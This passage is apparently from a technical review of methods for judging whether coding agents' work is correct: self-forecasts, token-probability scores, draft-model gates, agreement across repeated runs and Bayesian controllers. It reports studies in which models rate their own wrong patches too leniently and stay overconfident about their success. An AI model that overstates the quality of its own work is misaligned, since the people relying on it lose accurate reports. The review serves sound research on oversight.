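| Gemini 3 Pro | −2 points | 10 points | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 points | 12 points | 0.09 |

GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence fell about equally for good and bad patches. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro seem to have found some real defects, but none of the changes in ranking is significant at the usual 0.05 level. Improved ranking is a reasonable guess for those two models, but only the general drop in confidence is well established.

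The difference probably arises because a reviewer told to find bugs will nearly always object to something. Its objections are informative only if it can tell a real defect from a harmless oddity. Later GPT models have this problem even without such a prompt. In Cuadron and Gupta's tests, GPT-6 Astra rejected about 60% of wrong implementations and 58% of correct ones. Claude Opus 5.5 rejected only about 23% of the wrong ones and 8% of the correct ones, but its objections were more informative.

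Raising a model's effort setting, which controls how much it works before answering, can also have either effect. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude models review 55 wrong and 35 correct patches for Django, a Python web framework. At medium effort, Opus 5.5 caught 11 more wrong patches than at low effort and rejected no additional correct ones. With the same increase in effort, Haiku 5.5 rejected 8 more wrong patches and 5 more correct ones, about 15% of each group, so it became stricter without getting better at telling the two apart.

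Calibration and ranking also diverge when forecasts are combined. When Kaddour and colleagues took the higher of GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts from before and after the work, they got its best AUROC, 0.68, and its worst ECE, 0.44. A developer who plans to recalibrate anyway should choose the method that ranks best and ignore its raw calibration. With only 100 tasks, though, the 0.68 may be partly luck.

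A model may also judge its own work too leniently. On 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex estimated an average 74% chance of success for its own patches and 51% for Gemini's, while Gemini estimated 72% for its own and 91% for GPT's. Both models rated GPT's patches higher, so bias toward its own work can't explain Gemini's overconfidence, though it may contribute to GPT's. In Cuadron and Gupta's much larger test, three newer GPT models accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations but only 37% to 52% of other models' wrong implementations.

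### Declining work before it starts

An agent that forecasts its success before attempting a task can still decline the task. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to forecast their success on 1,140 short Python tasks. All were overconfident, but most were better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to succeed. Stronger models were not generally better at this ranking, though successive Claude models did improve. The researchers turned off hidden reasoning because a reasoning model could otherwise solve a short task before giving its forecast.

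Each model then chose whether to accept or decline nine contracts, offered one at a time, and learned the result of each one it accepted. A correct solution earned $1 and a wrong one lost $1, and the model had a 50% chance of being able to solve each task. Accepting every contract or declining at random earns nothing on average, so a model can expect to profit only by judging which tasks it is less likely to solve and declining those.

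Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept about half of the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profits rose even though its AUROC did not improve. GPT-4.1 stayed overconfident, kept accepting contracts and earned about nothing. All the models made roughly rational choices given their own forecasts, so the bad decisions came from the forecasts. Claude Sonnet 3.5 had been accepting too many contracts for its ranking of the tasks to matter. Correcting its overconfidence helped because it could already rank them to some extent. GPT-5.2-Codex was much less able to rank tasks on SWE-bench Pro.

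In a third experiment, ten models worked on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and gave a new forecast after every tool call. Only four ranked the tasks significantly better at the end than after the first call. The Claude Sonnet models became more confident as they worked, whereas Kaddour and colleagues saw confidence fall. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on tasks they went on to solve, then slowly gained it on the others too, so their ranking first improved and then became worse than it was at the start. Reasoning models did no better than the rest. The studies used different models, tasks and prompts, so coding agents probably don't consistently gain or lose confidence as they work.

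### Do newer models judge their work better?

The overconfidence may have shrunk since these tests simply because models now solve more tasks. According to OpenAI, the best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that solves 80% of its tasks and still forecasts 75% is well calibrated on average, even if its forecasts are no higher for the tasks it solves than for those it fails. A better test of newer models is therefore how well their forecasts rank tasks by likelihood of success.

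The recent studies use accept-or-reject verdicts instead of probabilities. Because a verdict has only two possible values, its AUROC is the average of the share of wrong patches rejected and the share of correct patches accepted.

Cuadron and Gupta gave each of ten models 1,090 pairs of implementations. Both implementations in a pair came from the same model and answered the same request, but only one was correct. Opus 5.5 did best, with an AUROC of about 0.58, and the other nine ranged from 0.49 to 0.54. GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts, from a few model generations earlier, also had an AUROC of about 0.58.

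Shen and colleagues report much better results for the same Opus 5.5, equivalent to an AUROC of 0.74 at medium effort. Their wrong and correct patches came mostly from different issues, so a reviewer could do better by recognizing which issues were hard. The pairs in the BOBA test remove that advantage, so they are a better guide for an agent choosing between two patches for one bug. The Django test is closer to the task of deciding which of a day's patches to send to a person.

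Even there, Opus 5.5 at medium effort accepted 26 of the 55 wrong patches. Shen and colleagues calculate that if 16.7% of incoming patches are wrong, its review raises the share of correct patches from 83.3% before review to 90.9% among those accepted, for about 9 cents a patch. The review is useful, but it is no substitute for a human reviewer where a mistake would be serious. Opus may have performed better than these figures suggest, because 32 of the patches counted as wrong failed a test for something the issue may not require.

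Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers could only read, while the reviewers in both newer studies could also write and run tests. In the BOBA study they did so in 94% to 98% of reviews, and those reviews were hardly more accurate than the rest. Letting reviewers run code may therefore not help much, although it seems an obvious remedy. *The Confidence Dichotomy*, by Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, found that search tools make agents severely overconfident, and contrasts these with tools that verify a result by running code.

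When a model misunderstands a task, the tests it writes for itself often contain the same error. In *FeatureArc* (2026), the hidden tests passed in 52.9% of coding runs that ended with the agent's own tests passing, and in 47.9% of runs that ended with the agent's own tests failing.

Information from outside the agent helps much more. When Cuadron and Gupta told agents only that verification had failed, the agents repaired 28% to 60% of the newly failing tests at the next step, compared with 8% to 30% without the message. For work that matters, a developer should work on getting that kind of signal before refining the wording of a request for confidence.

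A model's internal activity may also contain information that its stated forecasts leave out. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the hidden states of two coding models. These classifiers predicted, with an AUROC of up to 0.83, whether the current code was fully correct. Users of commercial models can't apply this method because they don't have access to the hidden states.

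## Reading token probabilities: a small model that vetoes doubtful code

Token probabilities are easier to obtain than hidden states. The software running a language model can save the probability of each token the model picks. A patch of 100 tokens comes with 100 probabilities, which an agent has to reduce to one score before it can use them in a decision.

### From many tokens to one score

The simplest scores are the average of the token probabilities and their product. Suppose a 100-token patch raises the session limit in the logout example, and 99 of the tokens have a probability of 0.99. The remaining token is the number 30, which has a probability of only 0.30 because the setting might be in seconds rather than minutes. If it is in seconds, the patch will log everyone out after half a minute. The average is 0.983. It would be 0.990 if the number also had a probability of 0.99, so the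 doubt about this crucial token lowers the score by only 0.007.

The product falls more sharply, from 0.37 to 0.11, but it also shrinks with length. A 300-token patch with every token at 0.99 has a product of 0.05, lower than that of the short patch with the doubtful number.

Neither score measures the probability that the code works. A model may split its probability between the names `limit` and `timeout` even when either would work. If it has misread the task, it may assign high probability to every token of a wrong program.

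*Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (Spiess, Gros and colleagues, 2024) tested both scores on GPT-3.5, CodeGen2 and Codex, an older model with the same name as the current agent. The models completed lines, wrote functions and repaired bugs. Of the line completions with an average token probability above 90%, only 52% passed their tests. Across models and tasks, the ECE of the two scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.73.

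The average token probability could also be too high, and the product too low. GPT-3.5 repaired 19% of the bugs in one set, where the average had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.73, so the average must have been around 0.92. On a set of short functions, 72% passed, but the product had an ECE of 0.71, so it must have been close to zero.

Platt scaling lowered the average ECE of all the confidence measures in the study from 0.32 to 0.03. Spiess and colleagues warn that a lower ECE can hide the base-rate problem described earlier, which they call "bucket collapse". They therefore also report a skill score, the fraction by which a forecast's Brier score improves on that of always forecasting the base rate. That baseline scores 0 and perfect forecasts score 1. The best skill score after scaling was 0.15. When the scaling was fitted on line completion and then applied to whole functions,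 the skill score was −1.28, much worse than always forecasting the base rate.

### Looking only at the doubtful tokens

If one token can break a program, a score should perhaps ignore the tokens the model was confident about. *Code Is More Than Text* (2026) computes the entropy (the spread of the model's probabilities) at each position and averages only the five highest values. With Qwen3-14B, this predicted which programs were correct with an AUROC of 0.728, compared with 0.657 for the average over all tokens. With two other open models, the AUROC rose from 0.483 to 0.588 and from 0.547 to 0.673. The entropy of the comments alone scored 0.375, which is worse than guessing, so uncertainty in the comments tended to accompany correct code.

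Some of the gain may come from program length. A longer program has more chances to contain five very uncertain tokens, and harder tasks usually need longer programs.

*AdaDec* (2025) measured token entropy at the points where failing programs departed from the correct logic. The median there was 1.26, compared with 0.03 elsewhere. However, the mean elsewhere was 0.30, ten times the median, so a minority of harmless tokens must also be very uncertain. The figures would fit if a fifth of the other tokens were about as uncertain as the wrong one. Flagging tokens at that level of entropy would then raise some 40 false alarms in a 200-token program.

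Outside code, the benefit of measuring local uncertainty has also been modest. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2026) found in *TRACE* that, among answers with similar average uncertainty, those with a sharp local spike were wrong more often. A score for question answering that included such features reached an AUROC of 0.792, compared with 0.758 for the best simple likelihood score.

*Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, October 2026) provides the least favourable evidence. It tested 17 uncertainty scores computed from programs written by four open models, and six more computed from the prompt alone. The best of the 17 for each model and benchmark had an AUROC between 0.598 and 0.696, and no single score was consistently best. On one set of short functions, OpenCoder's average token probability was 0.924 for programs that passed and 0.922 for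 programs that failed. For the least confident tenth of the tokens, the averages were 0.550 and 0.542.

On harder tasks that use many software libraries, two of the models gave higher confidence to failing programs than to passing ones. CodeLlama's confidence averaged 0.956 on failing programs and 0.943 on passing ones, and none of the programs in its top quarter by confidence passed. An agent that accepted only high-confidence code would have done worse than one that chose at random.

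Recalibration didn't make the scores much more useful than the base rate. Platt scaling cut the Brier score of CodeLlama's average confidence on those tasks from 0.856 to 0.061, the same as always predicting the base rate. The highest skill score after recalibration, over all the models and tasks in that test, was 0.041. All four models are old and small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and they wrote single programs without tools. A current agent may do better, but a developer shouldn't assume that it does.

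### A classifier over the whole run

An agent's run contains more information than a single program, because its confidence can change from one step to the next. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, introduced a method called Holistic Trajectory Calibration that uses these changes. It summarises the token log-probabilities of a run in 48 numbers:

- how confidence moves between steps
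- how much it varies within a step
- how confident the first and last steps are
- how many steps there are and how long they are.

A logistic regression multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of success. One version keeps all 48 numbers but shrinks their weights, while the other removes most of the numbers, leaving about five on one benchmark. The model is kept simple because labelled runs are hard to obtain. With 100 to 400 labelled runs, its errors were smaller and varied less than those of neural networks.

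On short factual questions, the smaller version had an AUROC of 0.752, compared with 0.692 for the average log-probability of the whole run. On graduate-level science questions, it had 0.706, compared with 0.649. The smaller version is a real improvement, but it is still far from reliable enough to trust without another check.

The calibration transfers less reliably than the ranking. A classifier trained on multiple-choice exams ranked runs on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, about as well as a classifier trained on that test (both had an AUROC of about 0.64). But its ECE was 0.504, compared with 0.031 for the other classifier, because it had not learned how rarely runs on the harder test succeed.

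The method also needs the agent's own token probabilities, which the providers of many leading models hide.

### Speculative Uncertainty: a second model rereads the text

Grotov and Malykh (2026), in *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?*, avoid this obstacle by taking the probabilities from a different model. Their method, Speculative Uncertainty, reverses speculative decoding, a technique for speeding up language models in which a small "draft" model proposes tokens and a large model checks them. In their method, the large model writes and the small one scores the output.

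1. The draft model, Qwen3-4B, trains on 10,000 recorded runs of a much larger agent, Qwen3-Coder-480B, until it can predict the agent's text reasonably well.
2. Before each new action runs, the draft rereads the agent's text in a single pass, which takes about a tenth of a second. It generates nothing.
3. At every token, the program computes three numbers (surprisal, gap and entropy) from the draft's probabilities.
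4. It separates the agent's reasoning from its actions, meaning the tool calls and the code in them, over the last three steps.
5. It summarises each of the three numbers in eight ways for each kind of text, including the mean, the extremes, the trend and the averages of the first and last tenth. That makes 2 × 3 × 8 = 48 features, and the lengths of the two kinds of text bring the total to 50.
6. A logistic regression turns the features into a score for how likely the action is to run without an error.
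7. If the score is below a threshold, the gate blocks the action, adds a hint that it would probably fail, and asks the agent to plan again. After a set number of retries, it gives up and flags the result as low-confidence.

In the earlier session limit example, the agent wrote 30. At that position, the draft gives 1800 a probability of 0.6, 30 a probability of 0.3 and 300 a probability of 0.1.

- **Surprisal** is the negative logarithm of the probability of the token the agent wrote: −ln 0.3 = 1.20.
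- **The gap** is how far that token falls below the draft's favourite: ln 0.6 − ln 0.3 = 0.69.
- **Entropy** doesn't depend on which token the agent wrote. Here it is 0.90.

If the agent had written 1800, the surprisal would have been 0.51 and the gap 0, while the entropy would have stayed at 0.90.

Step 4 separates reasoning from actions because a single average would partly cancel two opposite effects. In 500 recorded runs, the draft's entropy was higher than usual in the reasoning before a failing action but lower than usual in the action itself. The lower entropy in failing actions resembles what Rathnasuriya and Yang saw in CodeLlama, whose failing programs were more predictable than its passing ones.

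The table shows how well each score predicted, on SWE-bench Verified, whether an action would run without an error.

| Score | Needs the agent's own probabilities | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's stated confidence | No | 0.57 |
| Untrained draft | No | 0.61 |
| Trained draft, reasoning and actions pooled | No | 0.71 |
| Trained draft, reasoning and actions apart | No | 0.76 to 0.77 |
| Average log-probability, whole run | Yes | 0.65 |
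| Average log-probability, final block only | Yes | 0.68 |
| Holistic Trajectory Calibration | Yes | 0.82 |

Most of the improvement comes from training the draft model on the agent's text. It then outperforms simple averages of the agent's own probabilities, which shows how much information averaging discards. Holistic Trajectory Calibration does even better, as expected, because it has direct access to those probabilities. Grotov and Malykh didn't try separating the agent's probabilities for reasoning from those for actions, which might raise the 0.82 further.

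A draft model trained on one agent's text is less useful for another agent. The draft model trained on Qwen's text had an AUROC of 0.69 on the actions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a closed model, compared with 0.76 for one trained on Claude's text.

### The veto on 1,000 actions

Without the gate, 21% of the agent's actions on SWE-bench Verified failed to run. The gate caught 72% of the failing actions (its recall) and wrongly blocked 14% of the good ones (its false-veto rate). For 1,000 proposed actions, that gives:

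| | Would fail | Would run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 151 | 111 | 262 |
| Allowed | 59 | 679 | 738 |
| Total | 210 | 790 | 1,000 |

Let e be the loss from a failed action, including the time to run it, read the error and try again, and let c be the cost of planning again. If every new plan worked, the gate would save 151e and cost 262c. It would therefore pay when

e/c > 262/151 ≈ 1.7

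This is the earlier threshold rule in another form, because 0.58 of the blocked actions would have failed and 1 divided by 0.58 is about 1.7.

But new plans fail too. The measured error rate with the gate was 15%, or 150 failures per 1,000 actions. The gate let 59 failures through, so if each block led to one replacement that ran, the other 91 came from the 262 replacements. That is a failure rate of about 35%. The gate then prevented only 60 failures, not 151, and the condition becomes

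e/c > 262/60 ≈ 4.4

A failed action can plausibly consume that much, because its output stays in the context that the agent rereads at every later step, and because agents often repeat the same mistake several times. The average number of tokens per task did fall by 14%, but some of that saving may have come from the gate giving up on hard steps, which also uses fewer tokens.

### Fewer errors but fewer solved tasks

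The share of tasks the agent solved fell from 49% to 44%. On DA-Code, a set of data-analysis tasks, the drop was much smaller. The token figures below are scaled so that the average per task without the gate is 100.

| | SWE-bench Verified, no gate | With gate | DA-Code, no gate | With gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions that fail to run | 21% | 15% | 14% | 6% |
| Tasks solved | 49% | 44% | 64% | 63% |
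| Tokens per task | 100 | 86 | 100 | 81 |
| Tokens per solved task | 204 | 195 | 156 | 129 |

On SWE-bench Verified, the lost solutions offset most of the saving. If an average task uses $1 of tokens, the gate saves $14 over 100 tasks but loses five solutions. That is a good trade only if a solved task is worth less than $2.80, and a fixed bug is usually worth far more to a team. The case for the gate is much stronger on DA-Code, where it saves $19 for one lost solution.

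Grotov and Malykh ran each test only once. If we treat the two results as independent samples of 500 tasks, the true change on SWE-bench Verified could be anything from a loss of 11 percentage points to a gain of 1. A loss is still the best guess, which isn't surprising because the gate also blocks good actions. The recorded training runs averaged 33 tool calls. At the rates above, the gate would block between three and four good actions in a run of that length, and each block could lead the agent to abandon a sound plan.

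Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, describe this trade-off with three rates. Let p be the share of tasks the agent fails without interventions, r the share of those that the interventions rescue, and d the share of otherwise successful tasks that they spoil. The success rate changes by pr − (1 − p)d, so intervening helps only when

p > d/(r + d)

For the gate on SWE-bench Verified, p is 0.51. If the gate rescued 5% of the tasks that would have failed, it must have spoiled about 15% of those that would have succeeded to produce a five-point loss. At those rates, the gate would help only an agent that fails more than three quarters of its tasks.

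Better prediction doesn't necessarily solve this. Vasudev and colleagues trained a critic that predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.94, then let it undo an agent's last action or add a warning. On multi-step questions, one model's success rate fell by about 26 percentage points. In a household simulation, the same critic raised another model's success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%. None of these were coding tasks, but any veto raises the success rate only if it rescues more failing runs than it derails successful ones.

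### Running is not the same as being correct

The gate predicts whether a command will finish without reporting an error, but finishing without an error is weak evidence that the command does what the user wanted. An agent could eliminate execution errors and still get every task wrong. For example, the patch that sets the session limit to 30 seconds runs without an error but isn't what the user wanted.

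Some useful actions also count as failures, because the study labels any command that returns a non-zero exit code, the usual sign of an error, as a failure. An agent that has found a bug will often write a test that reproduces it, and that test is supposed to fail. The search tool `grep` returns a non-zero exit code when it finds no match, even if the agent only wanted to confirm that nothing else used an old setting. A gate trained on these labels may learn to discourage reproducing bugs and checking for leftover references, which could explain part of the drop in solved tasks.

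The easier target also makes the method's score look stronger than scores for predicting correctness. A misspelled function name or a missing file is often visible in the text, unlike most misunderstood requirements. On held-out runs, the trained draft had a skill score of 0.215, compared with at most 0.041 in the study by Rathnasuriya and Yang.

However, a second model's probabilities can provide some information about correctness. Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026), in *Proxy Confidence*, used open models without extra training to score other agents' actions, and checked the scores against tests and known answers. When a large open model judged solutions to hard programming problems, the probability it gave to "yes, this is correct" had an AUROC of 0.825, compared with 0.598 for the agent's stated confidence.

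When a tool call contained a wrong value, the likelihood of the value itself was often more useful, but it could mislead. Suppose a user asks for a 45-minute limit. A scorer might give 30 a probability of 0.30 because it is a common default, and 45 only 0.15, so the wrong value scores higher. Zhao and colleagues correct for this by hiding the request and scoring the value again. If 30 then gets 0.40 and 45 gets 0.01, the request has made 30 slightly less likely and 45 fifteen times more likely, which favours the correct value. Without such a correction, likelihood sometimes ranked wrong calls above right ones, so a team has to check on its own labelled cases whether higher scores go with correct calls before using the score to gate them.

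They also tried letting the action run without a veto, then giving the agent both the result and the score so it could decide what to do next. On a set of command-line tasks, this raised the success rate from 39.9% to 51.8%, while replacing the score with a random number gave a much smaller gain that could have been chance. On a set of app-automation tasks, success rose from 59.5% to 73.1%, but random numbers worked just as well. The likely reason is that most errors in the second set raised an exception, which already showed the agent what was wrong, while half of the wrong steps in the first set produced no error message. The score was informative only for mistakes without an error message, which a gate trained on exit codes never learns to catch. This feedback suits actions that the agent can undo, since a warning after a deletion comes too late.

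## Comparing repeated attempts: agreement as a sign of correctness

Besides scoring a single output, an agent can attempt the same task several times and check how often the results agree. This needs no token probabilities, so it works with any model. *UCoder* (2025) states the underlying assumption that correct programs all produce the same outputs, while incorrect ones fail in different ways.

### Grouping by meaning

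The agent first has to group the results that mean the same. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, had models answer each question ten times and grouped two answers together if each implied the other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" therefore count as one answer. If pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, the semantic entropy is

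H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Semantic entropy is 0 when all the answers mean the same thing and rises as their meanings diverge. Averaged over 30 combinations of models and question sets, it detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.790. Entropy computed from token probabilities, which also counts differences in wording, reached 0.691.

Two programs mean the same thing if they give the same output for every possible input, but no general procedure can check this. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) therefore runs all the programs it compares on the same test inputs and groups the ones that give identical outputs.

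Suppose a model writes ten versions of a function that logs users out after 30 minutes of inactivity. Three inputs sort them as follows.

| Programs | Logged in 60 min ago, active 1 min ago | Logged in 10 min ago, active 1 min ago | Logged in 60 min ago, active exactly 30 min ago |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Stay | Stay | Stay |
| 2 | Stay | Stay | Log out |
| 3 | Log out | Stay | Log out |
| 1 | Log out | Log out | Log out |

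The first two inputs split the programs into groups of 6, 3 and 1. The programs in the group of three count from the login instead of the last activity, and the single program treats 30 as seconds. The entropy is 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The third input splits the largest group into 4 and 2, which raises the entropy to 1.28 nats and lowers the largest group's share from 60% to 40%, although no program has changed. A new input can split groups but never merge them, so weak inputs make programs look more alike than they are.

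Entropy treats a disagreement only at the exact boundary the same as a disagreement on every input. *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (He, Sharma and David, 2026) instead weights each group by how often its outputs differ from those of the program the user would receive. If that program comes from the group of four, the other groups differ from it on one, two and three of the three inputs. The score is 0.2 × 1/3 + 0.3 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.37, and the two boundary programs contribute only 0.07 of it. On a set of programming-contest problems, this score had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.84 for predicting whether the first program was correct, across four models including Claude Opus 4.5.

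Sometimes an agent can't run the code, for example because the code needs a private database, so it has to compare programs another way. *Functional Entropy* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) found that a tool made for comparing sentences groups programs badly. The tool put nearly all programs in one group, and for four of five models the resulting entropy was close to chance at predicting correctness on Python problems. When a language model judged whether two programs would behave alike, the AUROC rose to between 0.83 and 0.86 on Python, but it was only 0.63 to 0.70 on Java.

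### What disagreement proves

If two programs give different outputs for the same input, at least one of them is wrong. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, turn this into a bound that needs no reference solution. They define incoherence as the probability that two independently generated programs disagree on a random input. That can't exceed the probability that the first is wrong plus the probability that the second is wrong, so

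incoherence ≤ 2 × error rate

In the logout example, two randomly drawn programs (possibly the same one twice) disagree on the three inputs with probabilities of 0.48, 0.18 and 0.48, an average of 0.38. When two outputs disagree, at least one is wrong, so at least half of 38%, or 19%, of the outputs must be wrong, whichever programs are right.

Valentin and colleagues had each of 16 models write ten programs for every task in MBPP and HumanEval, two standard sets of short Python problems, and ran the programs on 1,000 generated inputs. Disagreement between a model's programs revealed errors in 69% of the MBPP tasks where the model made any, and in 66% of such HumanEval tasks.

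The theorem guarantees that the method has no false alarms only when every input has exactly one correct output. "After 30 minutes" doesn't specify what should happen at exactly 30, so both groups could be right. An alarm there doesn't indicate a bug, but it gives the agent a precise question to ask the user.

Also, an alarm means only that the model sometimes gets the task wrong. If nine of ten programs are right, the study counts the alarm as a correct detection, even though the agent would probably submit a correct program. This may be why He and colleagues found that incoherence predicted the correctness of the first program with an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.69.

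A lack of disagreement is weaker evidence of correctness. On MBPP tasks where the programs showed no disagreement, 19% of outputs were wrong on average, compared with 30% over all tasks. On HumanEval, the figures were 5% and 11%.

### Repeating whole agent runs

An agent's run also includes the actions it took before answering. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, gave four models 200 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several articles. The models used tools to search, retrieve an article and submit an answer. Each model answered every question ten times, for 8,000 runs in total. Mehta then counted the distinct action sequences for each question.

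| Model | Accuracy, at most two sequences | Accuracy, four or more | AUROC for detecting wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 41.2% | 0.78 |
| GPT-5 | 85.9% | 53.1% | 0.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% | 60.3% | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.3% | 64.7% | 0.71 |

The AUROCs come from whichever measure worked best for each model. For every model except Gemini, that was the spread of the final answers, not the number of action sequences. Some of the accuracy gap reflects difficulty, since hard questions cause both more varied searches and more errors. After Mehta controlled for difficulty, the link between the number of sequences and accuracy disappeared for Claude and was weak for GPT-5 and Llama.

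Agreement was more useful for deciding when to answer than for choosing an answer. Taking the majority of three runs raised accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. When only questions on which all three runs agreed were answered, three of the models answered 54% to 62% of the questions, with 87% to 88% accuracy. This rule hardly helped Gemini, which reached 73% accuracy.

Agreement also isn't evidence of correctness if the runs aren't independent. Gemini at first repeated the same sequence in over 99% of runs because its provider's interface ignored the randomness setting until Mehta changed a second setting.

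These question-answering tasks take about five steps, so only a few different sequences are possible. A coding agent can reach the same patch in far more ways.

### Five attempts, one mistake

The closest follow-up on coding agents is *Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026), which covers 50 issues from SWE-bench Verified with five runs per model. It shows how often repeated attempts fail together, but it isn't a direct replication because it doesn't report accuracy by number of command sequences.

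For most issues, either all five runs passed the hidden tests or none did. On 19 of the 50 issues, GPT-5 submitted five patches and all of them failed. The same happened on 33 issues for Llama 4, 7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For one issue in the astronomy library Astropy, the right fix was to delete a data conversion. Claude instead added a warning that the conversion would change in future, and all five of its patches failed. GPT-5 misread the issue in the same way, and its five patches also failed.

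Five failed patches could contain five different mistakes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the text of GPT-5's repeatedly failing patches overlapped by 0.27 on average, compared with 0.01 for patches from different issues. This difference is weak evidence of a shared misreading, because any two attempts at one issue tend to edit the same files. Mehta also reports better evidence, which is that the repeatedly failing patches resembled one another more than failing patches did on issues where the agent sometimes submitted nothing.

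Farquhar and colleagues warned that semantic entropy misses errors a model makes consistently. For example, a model may misread a vague request the same way every time. An agent's own tests can contain the same error as its program, and so can a formal condition that the model writes separately. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025) includes an example of such a condition.

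A second model helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. GPT-5 failed all five runs on 19 issues, and Mehta's overlap figure implies that Llama 4 also failed all five on about 17 of them. Claude failed all five on at most 7 of them, so it would have been the better second model. On 8 of the 50 issues, every model failed every run.

### Different commands, same effect

Conversely, runs can disagree in ways that don't matter. One run may read the settings file before the login code and another after it, yet both may make the same edit. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) found that runs counted as distinct often used mostly the same tools in a slightly different order. In Mehta's coding runs, the average similarity of command sequences for the same issue was only 0.07 to 0.32, even though the outcomes usually matched.

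*GraphACM* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares actions only when two runs have reached the same state. The paper tests this on AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps by writing Python. In AppWorld, two runs are in the same state if they have made the same changes and read the same information. At each state that runs have in common, the method computes the fraction of pairs of runs that chose the same action, then combines these fractions into a score for the task.

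With ten runs per task and three models, counting distinct sequences predicted success no better than guessing (AUROC 0.48 to 0.53). The state-based score reached 0.75 to 0.88, but the models' stated confidence did nearly as well (0.73 to 0.87), so comparing actions added little on these tasks. The state-based score was weaker on simulated shopping (0.64 to 0.72), where failed runs often followed the same steps as successful ones.

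A coding agent can avoid much of this problem by comparing the behaviour of finished patches instead of the text of commands. This works less well on larger programs. He and colleagues' AUROC fell to 0.67 on tasks with many software libraries and several acceptable outputs, even after they grouped programs by the requirements each one met instead of by exact output.

### When extra attempts are worth the cost

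Extra attempts at a single function take little time. In the study by He and colleagues, generating ten programs and running them on ten inputs took about six seconds and gave an AUROC of 0.84. Three programs and three inputs took about two seconds and still gave an AUROC of 0.78. Valentin and colleagues found that two programs from GPT-4o revealed 40% of the faulty MBPP tasks, ten revealed 72% and fifty revealed 81%.

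Whole runs cost much more. In Mehta's coding study, one run cost $3.26 with Claude and $0.62 with GPT-5. Two more Claude runs would therefore cost $6.52, while a ten-minute test suite on a machine rented for $0.60 an hour costs $0.10. A test can also expose a mistake that all the attempts share, if it covers the right behaviour. An agent should run the existing tests first and consider more attempts when the tests leave important behaviour unchecked.

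Whether those attempts are worthwhile depends on what the agent would do with the result. Suppose again that a review takes 20 minutes and catches any mistake, and that merging a wrong patch loses 60 minutes. Claude solved 65% of the issues per run, so reviewing every patch takes 1,000 minutes for 50 issues, which is slightly better than reviewing none. Now suppose five patches behave alike exactly when all of them pass or all of them fail, and the agent skips the review in those cases.

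Claude's patches would agree on 34 issues, 27 of them correctly. Merging the 7 wrong patches would lose 420 minutes, and reviewing the 16 issues without agreement would take 320. The total of 740 minutes is 260 less than reviewing every patch would take, but the extra runs would cost $652, or about $150 per hour saved. For GPT-5, the totals imply that at most 20 issues passed on all five runs, while 19 failed on all five. Skipping the review when its patches agree would therefore lose at least 29 minutes per issue on average, which is more than the review takes. The agent should review every GPT-5 patch, so the extra runs would be wasted.

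Repeated runs also need separate copies of the project so that earlier attempts don't affect later ones. Sampling only the next action avoids the need for copies, since the agent can propose ten commands without running any. But agreement on an early action is a weak predictor of whether the whole task will succeed. In Mehta's question-answering runs, agreement at the second step had an AUROC of 0.49 to 0.60. Early disagreement is also often harmless. In one household task that Ma and colleagues describe, five runs began by looking around, five went straight to a counter, and all ten succeeded.

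Sampling the next action is enough when the decision concerns that action alone and the agent can preview its effect. Before deleting old branches, an agent can generate ten search patterns and list the branches that each one matches. Different patterns that match the same branches count as agreement. If seven lists contain the same four branches and the other three also include `fix-login`, the agent should ask about `fix-login`. Even if all ten lists match, they may all include remote branches when the user meant only local ones. Ma and colleagues therefore warn against authorizing consequential actions based on consistency alone.

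## Combining tests and reviewers into one belief: Bayesian control

A coding agent often has several weak signals about the same program. For example, the code may parse and pass the example tests, but a second model may object when it reviews the code. Before running an hour-long test suite, the agent needs to combine these signals into one probability that the program is correct. *Bayesian control for coding agents*, by Papamarkou, Smirnov and colleagues (2026), does this with Bayes' rule and builds a complete decision policy on it. The policy runs in a controller, a program outside the language model, so the model doesn't have to act on probabilities in its prompt, unlike in Calibrate-Then-Act.

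### One hidden fact and four actions

The controller tracks whether the current program is correct. It can't observe this directly, so it keeps a belief b, the probability that the program is correct given everything seen so far. At the start, b is the share of the model's past first attempts that were correct. At each step, the controller can:

- consult a critic, a cheap check that returns pass or fail and is sometimes wrong
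- regenerate the program, which may fix it or break it
- run the verifier, an expensive test suite whose result counts as the truth
- stop and deliver nothing.

The experiments used three critics. One checks the syntax, one runs the public tests that come with a problem, and one asks Claude Haiku 4.5 to read the change and reply with pass or fail.

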